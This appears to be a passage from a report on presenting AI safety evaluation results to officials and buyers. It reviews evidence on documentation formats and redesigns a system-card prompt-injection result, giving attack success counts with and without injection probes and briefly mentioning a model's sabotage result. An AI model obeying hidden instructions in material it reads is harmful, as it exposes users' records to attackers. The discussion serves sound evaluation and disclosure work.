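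Comparing options doesn't make people look at the quality of the evidence either. In *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) surveyed 1,713 employees of US cities and counties, a few of them elected. Each saw pairs of hypothetical programmes side by side, with 15 facts about each, and said which they would recommend, if any. The researchers varied the facts at random to see which ones affected the recommendations.

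| Change in the table | Increase in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 points |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | 8.9 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants in the evaluation instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomized experiment instead of focus groups | 2.2 points (could be chance) |

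Officials also rated the same kind of programme evaluation as more trustworthy when it reported a large effect. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo. If the same happens with safety reports, readers will think a model was better tested when its failure rate is very low.

When effects were large, officials were also over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme if the table gave the effect as a percentage change rather than in percentage points. A developer could correctly describe a fall in successful attacks from 9.26% to 2.05% as "78% fewer" or "7.2 points lower", and on this evidence the first will win more support.

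Only 0.7% of the people invited took part, and no real programme depended on their answers. Some participants may not have known why a randomized experiment is better than a focus group, and an explanation might have helped them. Still, the result suggests that printing the test conditions may not be enough. Shortening the table may not help either, since choices in pilot studies were much the same whether a table had fewer than 10 facts or more than 20.

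### Formats designed for AI

Designers of AI documentation have mostly asked people what they think of a format. In 2022 Crisan and colleagues built an interactive model card for software that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Users could type in their own sentences, upload data and see how the model performed on particular groups of examples. The team showed versions of the card to 10 specialists and then to 20 analysts without specialist training, and recorded what they said as they explored it.

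Those sessions produced useful advice, such as adding warnings and making it clear which parts of the page are clickable. An AI ethics lead said that definitions alone would not be enough: "Help me understand why this matters." The aim was to encourage "productive skepticism", in which users question a model and then check. This could help a buyer, who could type in a resident's question instead of trusting a benchmark. But interviews about a card can't show whether it helps users judge a model more accurately, and trying a few examples could make them overconfident.

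Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards, a website that opens in a summary view. This view explains in plain language what a test measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. If the settings are missing, it shows the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The research view lists the missing settings by name.

The site also places every score in a hierarchy of up to five levels. For example, a report might say that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems. The site breaks this down as follows:

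1. Family: MATH
2. Composite: the collection of tests run by Artificial Analysis
3. Benchmark: MATH-500
4. Split: advanced mathematics
5. Metric: accuracy

A reader can then see that the score comes from one version of the test and one way of marking it. The same structure would separate prompt injection in coding from prompt injection in computer use. It would also separate the share of attempts that succeed from the share of scenarios where at least one attempt succeeds.

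Policy staff who saw the site liked it. One said it was better than other ways of reviewing results, and another called the time it saves "huge". Reuel and colleagues plan to test how well people can use it. Until they do, nobody knows whether the summary view helps people reach the right conclusion or only saves them time.

The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, a guide on the site, suggests sentences that officials can responsibly use, such as one giving the share of a model's results that came from independent testers, and tells them not to call any model "the safest". The advice is sensible, but the site also puts a badge on each model showing how much of its record is documented, such as 36%, and a hurried reader could take that for a safety score. The guide also calls an undisclosed detail a claim "intentionally not made", which is too strong because the site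 can miss details that a developer did publish.

Other proposals concentrate on what a report should contain. STREAM is a standard for reporting AI evaluations in enough detail for outsiders to judge the results. It began with evaluations of chemical and biological risks. Reuel and colleagues compared report formats and judged that STREAM covers part of what a report needs, but does not provide separate views for different readers. In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, draft guidance for organisations that develop or test models. Such instructions for writers can make results easier to check and compare, but a report could follow them fully and still confuse a legislator.

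A safety case goes further by setting out an argument. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail use them to show that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. The writer starts with a claim about a particular use, divides it into smaller claims, and ties each one to evidence. The benefits office might start with "A resident cannot use the chatbot to read another resident's records":

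| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The chatbot can open only the records of the person logged in | Review of its access permissions |
| Instructions hidden in a resident's notes don't change this | Attack test on the finished chatbot |
| Staff would notice a leak within a day | None yet |

The last row shows the method's appeal, which is that an empty cell in an argument is hard to miss. A system card can report dozens of good results without revealing that nobody has tested the one thing this office depends on. But the writer chooses the claims, and can omit a row as easily as a developer can omit a test.

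| Format | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|
| Interactive model cards | 30 people explored and discussed them |
| Evaluation Cards | Interviewees liked them, and the team plans usability tests |
| STREAM | No known test on readers |
| NIST's draft AI 800-2 | No known test on readers |
| Safety cases for AI | No known test on readers |

### One safety result, redesigned

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that 2.05% of a trained attacker's attempts against a coding agent succeeded when injection probes were on. The layout below presents the same result for a buyer. The counts of 164 and 741 are the published percentages multiplied by 8,000 attempts.

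| Element | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Can an attacker make a coding assistant obey instructions hidden in the material it reads? |
| Answer and limits | Yes, in this test. With 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, the attacker succeeded at least once in 18. The attacker had trained on these scenarios, so most real attackers would find it harder. |
| Count | 164 of 8,000 attempts succeeded (2.05%). |
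| Test configuration | Claude Fable 5.1 with injection probes, a filter that inspects incoming material. Check that your version includes them. |
| Comparison | Without the probes, 741 of 8,000 attempts succeeded (9.26%), with at least one success in 31 scenarios. In that test, another filter passed 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. |
| Who tested it | Result published by Anthropic, the model's developer. |
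| Not tested | Your own code, tools and permissions. How often attackers will try. How much damage a successful attack would do. |
| Detail | Link to the prompt injection section of the system card. |

A finished version would also say whether anyone outside Anthropic had repeated the test. The evidence for the eight elements varies a great deal.

| Element | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Policy staff asked for help in relating scores to decisions | Requested, not tested |
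| Answer and limits | Summary tables had mixed results in medicine. News stories with cautions and less spin made readers less optimistic | Tested in other fields |
| Count | Readers of Cochrane's table lost track of what numbers referred to, and a revised table did well | Indirect |
| Test configuration | Local officials barely responded to an evaluation's method or size | Tested on similar facts, with little effect |
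| Comparison | Federal employees responded more to a programme's impact | Tested on policymakers, but not for accuracy |
| Who tested it | Policy staff asked for it | Requested, not tested |
| Not tested | Players in a disclosure game were too trusting of silence | Inferred |
| Detail | The Kenyan panel found a graded-entry summary clearer but understood it no better | Tested, with no gain in understanding |

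Nobody has tested the whole design, which could do better or worse than its parts. The evidence is least encouraging for the configuration line, but that line contains the fact most likely to make the result irrelevant to a buyer, so it ends with an instruction. Officials who ignore "with injection probes" as a technical detail may still act on "check that your version includes them", although this too is a guess.

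The link is for specialists, journalists and AI assistants who check whether the summary is fair. It probably won't improve the buyer's own understanding.

### Disagreement, selection and persuasion

A summary that gives one answer can hide disagreement among specialists. For example, Anthropic, Simula and the UK's AI Security Institute treated Mythos 5's sabotage result very differently, and no single line could represent all three views fairly. A summary can include both numbers when testers got different results. If they agree on the number but disagree about what it means, the summary could give each view a sentence and name who holds it.

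Printing a second tester's result next to the first would make the table longer, and readers may not use the extra lines. In Spohn and colleagues' experiment, repeating a study made little difference to officials unless the new result was even better than the old one. If officials treat AI tests the same way, they could overlook a second result that is worse than the first.

Fixed headings prevent some omissions, but someone still has to choose which test to report and which number to put first, and that is a harder problem. The redesigned result leads with 18 scenarios out of 40, which sounds worse than 2.05%. A developer could accurately fill in the same form using its test of known attacks, in which a single attempt had a 0.1% chance of success.

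The drug facts box offers a partial solution to the problem of sellers describing their own products. Schwartz told WFDD that the industry writes the standard prescribing information and then negotiates it with the FDA. She and Woloshin wanted the box to summarize what the FDA itself knows when it approves a drug. The EU's AI Office could write similar summaries for AI models, since it receives detailed reports that the public may not see. Outside the EU, a large buyer could put the questions in its contract and have the developer supply only the answers. Buyers and regulators have their own biases, but they don't earn money from selling the model.

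A clear layout may also make weak evidence more convincing. In *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone*, 311 women read one of three descriptions of a drug used for abortion. Those who read a version written around the facts needed for a decision averaged 6.34 on comprehension, compared with 5.40 for those who read the FDA's version. They also rated the scientific evidence for the drug's safety and effectiveness more highly. Their higher ratings may have been justified if they understood the evidence better, or the clear writing may have made the science seem stronger, as a large effect did for Spohn's officials.

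Other results are more reassuring. Brick and colleagues found that their table improved understanding without raising trust. A clear layout can also make a product's weaknesses easier to see. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, which Woloshin co-wrote, includes a facts box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. The box shows that the drug did not meaningfully improve memory, reasoning or functioning in the two main trials combined, and how often patients had brain swelling or bleeding.

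An experiment could separate understanding from persuasion by presenting strong and weak evidence in the same layout. Suppose officials who read ordinary paragraphs are 60% confident in a model after a large independent test and 50% confident after a small test by its developer. If the new layout raises both figures to 75%, it is persuading people. If it raises the first to 70% and lowers the second to 30%, it is helping them tell strong evidence from weak.
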